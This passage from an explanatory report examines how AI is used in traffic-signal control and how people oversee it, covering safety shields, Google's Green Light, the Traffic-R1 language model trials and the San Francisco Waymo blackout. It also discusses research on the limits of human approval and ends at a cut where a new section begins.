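A small error in the model can make the shield fail. Suppose the designer of the 120-second shield forgot that the first side movement needs 24 seconds of green when a pedestrian is crossing alongside it. The shield forces the switch at second 100, the first green runs from 105 to 129, and the second movement turns green at 134, which is 14 seconds late. A countdown that delays each change by 20 seconds would also make the shield fail, unless the designer moved the deadline for requesting the first switch to second 80.

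Emergency vehicles are harder to include. If one could hold the main street's green for up to 40 seconds, the shield would have to schedule the switch for second 60 or earlier in every cycle, even though such vehicles are rare. If the hold had no time limit, no shield could guarantee compliance with the rule. The agency would then have to exempt emergencies from the rule and decide how the junction should recover afterwards.

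The rule also determines which sensors the shield relies on. A rule that every side movement must turn green within 120 seconds needs only a clock and a record of the phases shown. A rule that applies only when a car is waiting needs a working detector, and if the detector is dead, the shield will never intervene. However, the simpler rule gives side movements a green even when no cars are waiting, and serving two empty movements takes 35 seconds from the main street, including clearance. It may still be the better choice where detectors are unreliable.

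Some shields allow a small risk because outcomes depend partly on chance. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, shields with risk thresholds of 1 percent and 0.1 percent still let through a few breaches. A junction with a 90-second cycle and a 0.1 percent risk of a breach in each cycle would average about one breach a day. That rate might be tolerable if a breach means a long wait, but not if it means a collision.

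Even a perfect shield enforces only the rules people wrote for it. The 120-second rule guarantees each side movement a 10-second green, enough for about five cars. It guarantees nothing to a sixth car, or to a pedestrian whose crossing the rule doesn't cover.

### Shields and the conflict monitor

A shield and a conflict monitor can both overrule a controller, but they catch different failures.

| | Conflict monitor | Shield |
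|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Voltages on the lamp circuits | The controller's next choice |
| When it acts | After a forbidden display has lasted a fraction of a second | Before the choice takes effect |
| What happens next | The signals flash until a person resets them | The signals show another permitted phase |
| A side street that never gets a green | Missed | Prevented, if the rule covers it |
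| A lamp switch stuck on green | Caught | Missed |

A shield can replace a blocked choice with a normal phase, so it can intervene many times a day without stopping the junction. This makes it suitable for enforcing limits on waiting times. But a shield is software that could fail along with the learned controller, so an agency should run it separately, for example in the ordinary signal controller, and keep the conflict monitor as a backup. Conflicting greens can kill people, so preventing them should not depend on a model of traffic.

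The shield should also have a backup timing plan that takes over when no permitted choice remains. Engineers can log every choice the shield blocks and review the count each week. If the count at one junction rises from five a day to 200, the traffic there probably differs from what the controller was trained on. Engineers could then withdraw the controller's authority over green times while they look for the cause.

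## Timing plans drafted by AI and approved by engineers

Shields and other automatic limits suit choices that a controller makes every few seconds. Timing plans change much less often, so some cities let AI draft the changes but leave the decision to their staff. Google's Green Light, launched in 2023, works this way.

### How Green Light infers a signal's timings

Engineers usually start a retiming from the existing plan and a traffic count. Green Light instead works out the plan from the movements of phones running Google Maps. According to Google Research's *Green Light*, it infers the cycle length, the split of green time, the time between phases, the coordination with neighbouring signals and whether the signal responds to detectors.

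Suppose queues on a main street start moving at 10, 100 and 190 seconds after eight o'clock. The starts are 90 seconds apart, which suggests a 90-second cycle. Phone data covers only some of the cars, so the software has to combine data from many days. This is difficult because a plan's cycle often begins at a different moment each day, so a green that started 10 seconds after eight on Monday may start 35 seconds after eight on Tuesday. One study listed by Google Research describes a way to estimate each day's starting time so that the software can line up the days.

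Green Light then measures how often drivers stop and how long they wait, and looks for changes that would reduce both. Most of its proposals are small, such as moving five seconds from one phase to another or changing the offset between two signals. City engineers see each proposal on a dashboard and accept or reject it. According to the Massachusetts Municipal Association, Google collects four to six weeks of data at a junction before making a proposal, and sends the city a report on the effects a month after the change.

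Green Light is not connected to the signals. An engineer who accepts a proposal enters it in the city's own system, which can take as little as five minutes. Green Light's authority mode is therefore to advise, and a fault or an intruder at Google could produce a bad proposal but could not change a light. Vancouver, which began a pilot on 17 July 2026, limits Google's involvement further. Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026) reports that the city will not give Google its timing plans and can leave the programme with 60 days' notice.

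Keeping the AI separate from the signals also saves work. In the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light*, Jascha Franklin-Hodge, Boston's former chief of streets, writes that the city had Green Light running within weeks. He estimates that a system connected to the signals would have taken months or years.

### Cities, junctions and results

Green Light was live in 18 cities in May 2025, according to Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025), and Daily Hive reported about 20 in summer 2026. Google Research describes it as available in over 100 cities, but many of those have probably not yet changed a signal. The number of junctions is a better measure of use. Google's *AI for sustainability* lists proposals for roughly 540 junctions by the end of 2025, about 420 of them added that year. Boston has made changes at more than a quarter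 of its 900 signalised junctions, so it may account for a large part of the worldwide total, although the two counts may not cover the same period.

Google's early figures suggested that Green Light could reduce stops by up to 30 percent and emissions at junctions by up to 10 percent. Later averages for stops are lower. Google estimated in *Driving a Sustainable Future* (2025) that stops fell by about 9 percent and fuel use by about 15 percent at 83 junctions in Brazil. It measured a sample of the junctions before and after the changes and extrapolated to the rest.

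Boston had the traffic data company INRIX evaluate its results. The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* reports that delay fell by an average of 13.5 percent at newly retimed junctions, and unnecessary stops by 20 percent. Franklin-Hodge later gave a similar figure, an average of 13 percent less delay, and said the city reversed the changes at about a third of locations because they did not help or made things worse. If the 13 percent covers only the changes that Boston kept, the average gain across everything it tried was nearer 9 percent.

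Some of Green Light's gains came from fixing broken detectors or timing plans that someone had set up incorrectly. These repairs are useful to a city, but they are not evidence that AI can write a better plan than an engineer. Henry Liu, a traffic researcher at the University of Michigan who is developing a similar system, said in Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* that such results depend on the baseline. He said his own system did well in one Michigan town partly because the town's fixed timings were out of date.

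Google estimates that Green Light prevented over 13,000 tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions in 2025, or about 24 tonnes for each junction. It calculates this by applying a fuel consumption model to vehicle movements from at least three weeks before and three weeks after each change. The estimate does not show whether smoother traffic reduces emissions in the long run, because faster journeys may encourage people to drive more.

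### Proposals that engineers reject or reverse

Franklin-Hodge writes that Green Light occasionally gets a junction's phases wrong, especially where many roads meet, because it infers them from the way cars move. The dashboard shows the inferred phases, so an engineer who knows the junction can compare them with the real ones.

A proposal can also be based on accurate data about cars but give pedestrians too little time to cross. At the junction described earlier, the side street's straight-on phase has 24 seconds of green because a pedestrian crossing the main street needs that long. If only two cars use the phase each cycle, most of that time looks wasted in data from drivers' phones. Moving five seconds to the main street would leave the pedestrian with 19, enough to cover 42 of the main street's 60 feet. Boston's standard gives pedestrians at least 20 seconds on a 45-foot crossing, regardless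 of traffic.

Franklin-Hodge gives the example of a busy junction near a train station, where a longer cycle might help drivers but would make pedestrians, the street's main users, wait longer. He thinks a more capable AI could not settle this, because it is a choice between values. In Greater Manchester, engineers often ignored Green Light's proposals during the early pilot because they had timed many signals to favour buses or to keep commuters out of residential streets, while the proposals were meant only to reduce the number of times cars stopped.

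Google and Boston report how many junctions they have worked on but not how many proposals the engineers rejected, so the share of proposals adopted is unknown. The City of Boston says its engineers assessed every proposal for safety, feasibility and effectiveness before using it, but about a third of the locations later went back to their old timings. Seattle also reversed a change that brought no net benefit.

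This can happen even after careful review, because people find it hard to predict how traffic will respond to a new plan. In another study that Google Research lists, researchers examined changes to cycle lengths in 10 cities with more than 9,900 junctions over 40 days, and found that many of the changes increased delay. An engineer can check a proposal against the junction's layout, pedestrians' needs and the city's priorities, but its effect on delay usually becomes clear only after it has been running for a few weeks. The follow-up report therefore matters as much as the approval.

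### Traffic-R1's two stages of training

Green Light adjusts existing plans. In *Traffic-R1*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a language model that drafts plans for the following day. They built it from Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It has 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), so it is small enough to run on a single graphics card.

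In training, the model receives a written description of one junction at one moment that gives the number of cars queuing for each phase and the number approaching at different distances. It writes out its reasoning and then chooses one of four phases.

The first stage of training used the judgement of 11 traffic engineers. For each of 3,000 situations, a language model suggested a phase, a simulator tested it and two of the engineers reviewed it. If they rejected the suggestion, they supplied a better one. The researchers kept only the final choices, without any reasoning, so that the model would have to develop its own.

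During this stage the model answers each question several times. An answer earns a reward for matching the engineers' choice and a further reward for following the required format. The training program then compares each answer with the others:

Advantage = reward − average reward for the group

Suppose the model gives four answers, all in the right format, and one matches the engineers' choice. Apart from the format reward, the matching answer gets 1 and the others get 0, so the average is 0.25. An answer's advantage is its reward minus this average, which is 0.75 for the matching answer and −0.25 for the others. The program makes the model more likely to produce answers with a positive advantage, and a penalty keeps each update small so that the model doesn't lose its general language skills.

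The second stage took place in a simulated grid of 16 junctions with up to 8,000 vehicles an hour. Here the reward came from queue lengths and waiting times over a whole series of decisions, and the program divided it equally among them:

Reward per decision = total reward / number of decisions

If 60 decisions score a total of −12, each counts as −0.2, whether it shortened the queues or lengthened them. This keeps the calculation manageable, but the model needs many runs to learn which decisions helped.

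Zou and colleagues tested the finished model in simulation, without further training, on five traffic datasets from the Chinese cities of Jinan and Hangzhou. Average travel times were 1.5 to 7 percent shorter than under max-pressure control. Results were more mixed against learned controllers that had trained on the test networks, although Zou and colleagues write that the model beat those too. One of them, Advanced-CoLight, had shorter travel times than the model on three of the five datasets but longer waiting times on all five.

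### Two hundred written incidents

Zou and colleagues tested the model on events missing from its training, using incident records from traffic departments that they condensed into 200 short descriptions. The correct answer was the phase traffic managers had chosen, and some incidents had two acceptable answers. When a school bus was loading children in the eastbound lane, for example, the managers gave the green to north–south traffic.

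| System | Parameters | Agreement with the managers |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | – | 25% |
| LLMLight, a language model trained for signal control | 7 billion | 42% |
| LALight, a language model that assists a learned controller | 72 billion | 82% |
| Traffic-R1 | 3 billion | 85% |
| Qwen2.5, general-purpose | 72 billion | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1, general-purpose | 671 billion | 93% |

This is a strong result for such a small model, although the two large general-purpose models did better. Both date from 2024 or early 2025, and current models would probably score higher. In a separate simulation covering many junctions, ambulances and other emergency vehicles had shorter travel times under Traffic-R1 than under either large model. In this simulation, each junction's copy of the model could send written messages to its neighbours, for instance to warn that an ambulance was coming.

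An 85 percent score means Traffic-R1 disagreed with the managers in about 30 of the 200 cases. The score counts these errors equally, but sending cars towards an injured pedestrian is much worse than choosing a poor signal phase for a road with slow traffic. An agency deciding whether to let the model act alone would need to know which cases it got wrong.

The answers also depended on details that a short description may leave out. The managers gave the green to east–west traffic when an accident was causing congestion in the eastbound lane, presumably to clear the queue, but gave it to north–south traffic when vehicles had spun out in the westbound lane. The right choice depends on whether cars can still get past, which a person looking at a camera can often see.

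### Ten junctions in a Chinese city

Zou and colleagues then installed Traffic-R1 on the official traffic platform of a large, unnamed Chinese city. The installation covered 10 connected junctions in a central business district, 600 to 800 metres apart and used by more than 55,000 drivers a day. They write that regulations and safety requirements prevented the model from controlling the lights directly, so they divided the work into two parts.

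For ordinary traffic, the process runs a day ahead:

1. A separate forecasting program uses the last 30 days of data to predict the next day's traffic.
2. Traffic-R1 drafts a timing plan from the forecast.
3. Experts at the traffic authority review the plan and give final approval.
4. The signals run the approved plan.

The model makes live changes only in response to incidents, and under expert supervision. Zou and colleagues do not specify whether an expert must approve each live change beforehand or the model makes the change unless an expert vetoes it.

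The six-week trial alternated weekly between Traffic-R1 and manual control by operators. The researchers measured queues between 4 p.m. and 7.30 p.m. on working days.

| | Manual control | Traffic-R1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average queue | 34.5 | 31.3 | −9.3% |
| Maximum queue | 50.3 | 48.1 | −4.4% |
| Staff time per day | Over 2 hours | About half an hour | About −75% |

The alternating weeks guard against seasonal effects, as in Peterborough's trial of Surtrac. But each system ran for only three weeks, or at most 15 evenings, and Zou and colleagues do not report how much the queues varied from evening to evening. A few unusually busy evenings could account for part of the difference. The trial also had no comparison with an adaptive system such as Surtrac, and it could not separate the language model's contribution from that of the forecasting program.

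The field trial and the incident test measured different abilities. In the test, the model read a description of an incident and chose a single phase. In the trial, it mostly wrote plans from a forecast, hours before they were needed. The shorter queues in the trial are evidence that its plans were good enough for experts to approve and use, but not that its live responses to incidents were safe.

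Traffic-R1 drafts routine plans that take effect only if people approve them, but a reader of the abstract could easily conclude that the model sets the lights by itself. According to the abstract, it "now manages signals affecting over 55,000 drivers daily", and Zou, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept the phrase when they published *Traffic-R1* at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. An agency that relied on the abstract might give a similar model direct control and cite this trial as a precedent, although the trial never tested that arrangement.

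Zou and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not study in detail how often the model's hallucinations, or false statements, would make signals unstable at a larger scale. Their deployment was small, and the traffic authorities restricted what they could do. They could not collect drivers' opinions either. They do not report how many draft plans the experts rejected or corrected, which would have been some of the most useful evidence about the model's reliability.

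### Beijing's pilot

Beijing has a larger system that appears to act faster. Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) reported in June that AI was adjusting signals at 19 junctions in Haidian district. Cameras and other sensors track vehicles, and a large AI model analyses traffic volume, queues and congestion. It can generate about 200 timing plans in 50 seconds. When a junction is congested, the system automatically lengthens a green light by 1 to 15 seconds.

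At 13 of the junctions, in the Sidaokou area, average speed rose by about 21 percent and a congestion index fell by about 19 percent. A 21 percent rise in speed shortens a journey by about 17 percent. Beijing Daily contrasts the system with fixed timing, which is a weak baseline. It doesn't explain how officials made the comparison or report how pedestrians' waiting times changed.

A month later, Beijing Daily's *北京红绿灯用上AI大模型！试点区域通行体验明显改善* (2026) described the Sidaokou junctions as the city's first use of a large AI model for signal control. Neither report identifies anyone who approves the timings, and it is unclear who holds that authority. Nobody could read 200 plans in 50 seconds. If people approve anything, it is more likely the rules for choosing a plan or the 15-second limit on extensions.

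That limit is more useful than a rushed review, but it doesn't cap the combined effect of the changes. At the junction with the 90-second cycle, extending each of the four phases by 15 seconds would lengthen the cycle to 150 seconds. A pedestrian who had just missed the Walk signal would wait up to a minute longer. Engineers would also need to set a maximum cycle length.

### Virtual Traffic Police

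A language model can also leave the choice of phase to a conventional controller and intervene only when something unusual happens. Wei, Wang and Yang (2026) designed such a system in *Virtual Traffic Police*. They argue that language models are too slow and too prone to false statements to choose phases directly, and might, for example, give a green to a blocked road. Their model reads a description of an incident and changes a few of the controller's settings, while the controller continues to run the lights.

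With max-pressure control, the settings are the rates at which cars can cross the stop line. In the earlier example, the side street got the green because its pressure was 4, against 2.5 for the main street. If a crash blocks northbound traffic on the side street, no cars can leave the northbound queue, and the language model should set that queue's rate to zero. Only the southbound queue then counts, so the side street's pressure falls to 2 and the main street gets the green. Without the change, the controller would keep giving green time to cars that cannot move.

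The model can consult a database of past incidents. Each entry records what happened, how it affected the traffic and how the controller's settings should change. A second call to a language model then checks whether the reasoning about traffic is sound and whether the changes have the right direction and size and apply to the right lanes. In Wei and colleagues' procedure, the new settings take effect even if the check finds a problem. The result of the check goes into the database to help with similar incidents later.

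They tested the design at one simulated junction, with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o as the language models. With max-pressure control in heavy traffic, a crash that blocked one approach caused an average delay of 306 seconds without the language model and 232 with it. For roadworks, the delay fell only from 140 seconds to 135. The database already held three examples of each kind of incident.

The training data had no examples involving ambulances or slow pedestrians, so these cases were a better test of how the model handled new situations. The table gives results in heavy traffic. The second controller, model predictive control (MPC), forecasts traffic a short way ahead and chooses the timings predicted to perform best.

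| Controller and language model | Ambulance delay: without the model, first time, second time | Older pedestrians who crossed in time: without the model, first time, second time |
|---|---|---|
| Max-pressure, DeepSeek-V3 | 98 s, 5 s, 0 s | 30%, 84%, 99% |
| Max-pressure, GPT-4o | 98 s, 71 s, 6 s | 30%, 98%, 99% |
| MPC, DeepSeek-V3 | 50 s, 4 s, 2 s | 19%, 40%, 83% |
| MPC, GPT-4o | 50 s, 28 s, 5 s | 19%, 86%, 97% |

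The model helped in every case and improved after feedback. But on a real street the first ambulance matters as much as the second, and with GPT-4o and max-pressure control the first ambulance lost more than a minute. The instructions also made a large difference. When Wei and colleagues gave the models only a basic description of the task and the incident, with max-pressure control, 4 percent of older pedestrians crossed in time with DeepSeek-V3 and 16 percent with GPT-4o, compared with 30 percent without any language model.

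Even in the second encounter, 17 percent of the simulated older pedestrians did not finish crossing in time under one combination. Setting crossing times is a poor use of a language model. These pedestrians walked at 0.7 metres per second, so an engineer can calculate how long they need and set the minimum green accordingly.

The conventional controller still limits the language model by keeping each green between 15 and 45 seconds, whatever the settings. But a false report of a blocked road could set that road's rate to zero and leave drivers there waiting through many cycles, because the maximum green ends one phase but does not guarantee that any particular phase comes next. The design has no step for human approval, and Wei and colleagues leave a safety filter to future work. An agency could reduce the risk by making every change expire after a few minutes unless an operator renews it.

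### When there is time to approve

Approval works for Green Light partly because engineers have few changes to approve. Boston changed 114 junctions between April 2024 and late May 2025, or about two a week.

The delay for review is also minor. A week of review gives up about 2 percent of the benefit of a plan that will run for a year. Green Light needs at least four weeks of data before it proposes a plan, so the review adds only modestly to the total time.

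The most important condition is that doing nothing must be acceptable. If Boston's engineers are too busy to look at a proposal, the old plan keeps running and traffic is no worse than before. They can reject anything they don't understand without finding an alternative. They may still miss errors, but they have no pressing reason to approve a plan they doubt.

Daily plans are harder to review. At the 10 Chinese junctions, staff spent about half an hour a day on all their work with Traffic-R1, or at most about three minutes per junction. At the same rate, 500 junctions would take 25 hours a day, the work of at least three people. The authority could reduce this work by reviewing only plans that differ from ones it has already approved. If Tuesday's forecast resembles the previous Tuesday's, the same plan can run again without a new review.

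Reviewers also need to consider how a change affects other junctions. Green Light can coordinate neighbouring signals but does not analyse a whole road or network, and Franklin-Hodge warns that a change that helps one junction may move the queue to another with less room for it. An approval request should therefore show the current and proposed timings, the time left for pedestrians and the expected queues at the next junctions. The engineer should also set a date for checking the results and keep the old plan ready.

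Incidents don't meet these conditions, because the existing plan may be sending cars towards a blocked road while the operator reviews a new one. Engineers can approve most of the response beforehand. For example, they might allow the system to stop giving an approach green time for up to 15 minutes when a crash closes it. An operator would then only have to confirm on camera that the road is closed, which is much quicker than judging a new timing plan.

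## The San Francisco blackout and the limits of human confirmation

Operators can confirm a road closure on camera only when they are free to look. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals across San Francisco. Without the signals, each of Waymo's driverless taxis had to either decide when to cross a junction or request confirmation from remote staff. The staff received more requests than they could answer, and many of the cars waited in the road.

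### The sequence of events

The power cut affected nearly a third of the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that 130,000 customers were without power at one point. The timeline below combines filings by Waymo (2026) and the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxi services.

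| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first signals go dark. Waymo reports no notable problems at them for the first few hours. |
| 2.20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation where the power cut began and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic. |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling cars because some of its own facilities have lost power. |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above the usual number. |
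| 5.14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out. A stopped Waymo car blocks its way, and it arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 5.32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for another fire. A Waymo car blocks one of their vehicles. |
| 5.55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service. |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about driverless cars. |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. More than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself. The figure counts stops, an average of nearly two per car, though some accounts of a later city hearing report it as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

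The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The true number was probably higher, because staff put emergencies ahead of record-keeping. By the city's count, first responders moved at least four cars, while Waymo knew of two. The city acknowledges that it can't fully separate the harm done by the cars from the harm done by the power cut.

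### Why the cars waited

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In some cases, however, a car had authority to act only after approval. It asked a remote staff member to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and stayed where it was until someone answered.

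Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its service, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Cars normally request confirmation for largely unrelated reasons, so the requests arrive at scattered times. During the blackout, hundreds of cars requested confirmation at once for the same reason.

Stopping to ask is also much safer for one car than for a whole fleet, because a single stationary taxi delays a few drivers, while dozens can close several streets. Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the taxis were blocking each other. If three cars are stuck in a row, approving the rear car's request doesn't help until the front car moves, so staff who treat each request separately may spend time on cars that can't move.

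Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem was an "operational management failure", not a failure of the software in the cars. That fairly describes the shortage of staff, but the software also had no adequate response when a request for confirmation went unanswered.

### Requests and staff per minute

The capacity of human approval is easy to calculate:

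Requests answered per minute = number of staff / minutes per request

Waymo's filing gives no request rate, so the following figures are invented. Suppose 800 cars are on the road and 10 staff each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car requests help after an average of 80 minutes of driving, which produces 10 requests a minute and leaves the staff idle half the time. In the blackout, the average falls to 16 minutes, and the rate rises to 50 requests a minute.

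A stopped car sends no new requests, so the queue eventually levels off. It does so when the cars still moving send exactly as many requests as the staff can answer:

| Situation | Requests per minute at first | Staff capacity per minute | Cars stopped once the queue levels off | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 10 | 20 | About 5 | 30 seconds |
| Blackout | 50 | 20 | 480 | 24 minutes |
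| Blackout, twice the staff | 50 | 40 | 160 | 4 minutes |
| Blackout, cars ask a third as often | 17 | 20 | About 10 | Under a minute |

In the second row, 320 cars are still driving and the other 480 are waiting in the road. Each moving car sends a request every 16 minutes, for a total of 20 requests a minute. Doubling the staff reduces the number waiting to 160. Cutting the number of requests by two-thirds almost removes the queue with no extra staff.

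In this example, the queue would also grow quickly, with about 300 cars standing still after 16 minutes. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after requests began to surge, but cars already waiting at junctions still needed an answer.

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for a national fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. It is hard to judge from that ratio whether the staffing was adequate without knowing how many requests each car makes and how long each request takes. At the same hearing, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio or say how long cars had blocked traffic.

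The city's emergency dispatchers were waiting in a separate queue. They made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls took 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. In June 2025, six months before the blackout, dispatchers had spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline during another emergency without getting an effective response.

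### Changes by Waymo and by California

Waymo responded partly by giving its cars more authority. It can now mark a region as blacked out, and cars there send fewer requests for confirmation about dark signals. One decision about the region replaces hundreds about single junctions, which is a much better use of a person's attention. Waymo also added an alert for sudden rises in requests. It told the city that it had improved staffing for major incidents and begun to rank problems by urgency.

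The 7,000 successful crossings are some evidence for this change, but they include crossings that a person had confirmed, so they don't show how safely the cars would have crossed without help at the junctions where they asked for it. Waymo would need to compare the staff's answers with what each car would have done alone. If the staff almost always confirmed the car's plan, the checks added delay but little safety.

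The state regulator had trouble getting the basic figures. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes a conference on 9 January at which Waymo disclosed little. The company released its count of stops three weeks later.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issued new rules in April, partly to carry out a law passed in 2024, before the blackout. The department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists a 30-second limit for answering first responders and a two-minute limit for directing cars to leave an emergency area. The department can also restrict a company's fleet size, or where and in what weather its cars operate. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and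 enforcement requirements*.

Three days later, Waymo cars contributed to gridlock after San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies. Lurie also cited reports that the manual overrides, which let first responders move a car, had not worked as designed.

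The California Public Utilities Commission moved more slowly on emergencies. In August its staff approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). San Francisco had asked the commission to take up disaster planning early, but the commission's proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026), issued in September, covered matters such as permits, exemptions and airports.

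A new state law addresses the queue. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), companies must have enough remote staff to respond immediately to every support request, and enough communications capacity for the most simultaneous sessions they expect. After a fleetwide failure, they must tell local authorities where their cars are and send technicians to any that staff can't recover remotely. Governor Newsom signed the law on 30 September 2026, but it does not take effect until July 2028. IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports penalties of up to $10,000 when a car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes.

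The law lets a company meet the staffing rule by hiring more people or by having its cars send fewer confirmation requests. It also makes an exception when a wider telecommunications failure cuts a car's connection. An earthquake could cut power and mobile networks together, and more staff would not help if that happened. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake.

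Preparing for another blackout does not cover every other common cause of trouble. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

### Skill, attention and trust

More staff would have shortened the queue, but they could still have given wrong answers. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why supervising an automatic system is harder than it looks. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then gets little practice, but has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job takes more skill than usual. A city that let a learned controller run its signals for five years might have nobody left in the traffic centre who could manage a flooded district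 by hand.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of loss in medicine, at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres adopted it and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

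Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation too much, from disuse, which is neglecting automation that would help. False alarms are a common cause of disuse. Suppose one timing plan in 1,000 is dangerous, and a checking program flags 99 percent of the dangerous plans and 5 percent of the safe ones. Only about one flag in 50 is then correct, and an engineer who has already dismissed 49 false alarms may dismiss the correct flag too.

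Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough scrutiny, is a form of misuse. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 percent.

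### Experiments on people and AI together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, pooling 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. An effect size is the difference in performance divided by the typical spread in performance, with 0.2 considered small and 0.8 large.

| Performance of people and AI together | Effect size |
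|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Compared with whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, in tasks that involved making a decision | −0.27 |
| The same, in tasks that involved creating something | +0.19, not clearly different from zero |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI usually improved people's results, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent and the two together 69 percent, because people could not tell well enough when to overrule the AI. In another, on identifying birds, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 81 percent and the two together 90 percent.

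These results don't justify removing people from every decision in which AI is more accurate on average. The experiments mostly measured average accuracy, while an approver at a road agency may be there to catch one disastrous plan a year. They also date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved greatly since then. If the pattern in the last two rows holds, better AI makes it harder for a reviewer to improve on its routine decisions.

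In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the supervision these policies expect. The policies can then make a faulty system seem acceptable and shift the blame for its errors to the person supervising it. Green proposes that an agency show evidence that its form of oversight works before it uses the system, and then submit that evidence to public review. This standard is demanding, but a road agency could meet much of it by testing its own staff.

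### Conditions for useful supervision

Defenders of human supervision can reply that many of these failures come from poor working conditions. A reviewer can do much better when they have enough time, information that the machine lacks, and real power to refuse. Boston's engineers have all three when they review Green Light's proposals.

A remote worker answering a stopped car is in a weaker position. The worker has seconds to decide, and has little independent information if the only view comes from the car's own cameras. Refusing is also risky, because the car may stay in the way of an ambulance. Under that pressure, the worker may approve a crossing that should have been checked more carefully.

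An agency can test whether its reviewers meet the conditions. It could slip 50 plans with known errors into a year's normal work, without connecting them to the signals, and count how many the engineers reject. Approval is a real safeguard if they catch 45, but if they catch only 10, the agency should improve the review or stop relying on it. It should also test reviewers at the busiest times, since someone who catches most errors at two requests an hour may miss them at 20.

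### When nobody answers

Even a good reviewer will sometimes be asleep, overloaded or cut off, so every request for approval needs a time limit and a default action. Engineers should choose the default in advance, and the machine must be able to carry it out without a network connection.

| Request | What should happen without an answer |
|---|---|
| Start a new timing plan | The old plan keeps running |
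| Keep withholding green from a road reported as blocked | The change expires and normal timings return |
| Resume normal signals after conflicting greens | The signals keep flashing |
| Let a car cross a dark junction | The car treats it as a four-way stop if its sensors show a clear path, and otherwise pulls over out of the traffic |

The first three defaults leave the junction in a state people have already approved. The fourth gives the car some authority to act alone, because waiting in a traffic lane is itself harmful. If the car can't judge whether the path is clear and has nowhere to pull over, stopping may still be the least bad option. The company should then limit how many cars can end up in that position, for example by sending no more into the area once the average wait for an answer passes one minute.

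The default also has to work when every machine uses it at once. An agency or company can test this in simulation by running the whole fleet, or every junction, for several hours with no staff available. If ambulances can't get through, the system isn't ready to depend on human approval.

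## The Moreton Bay pilot and the choice of who waits

Supervisors and default actions can keep a system working as its owners intended, but the owners first have to decide what it should do. At a junction, that largely means deciding who waits for whom. In July 2026 a council north of Brisbane, Australia, announced a small trial that raises this question.

### One junction in Petrie

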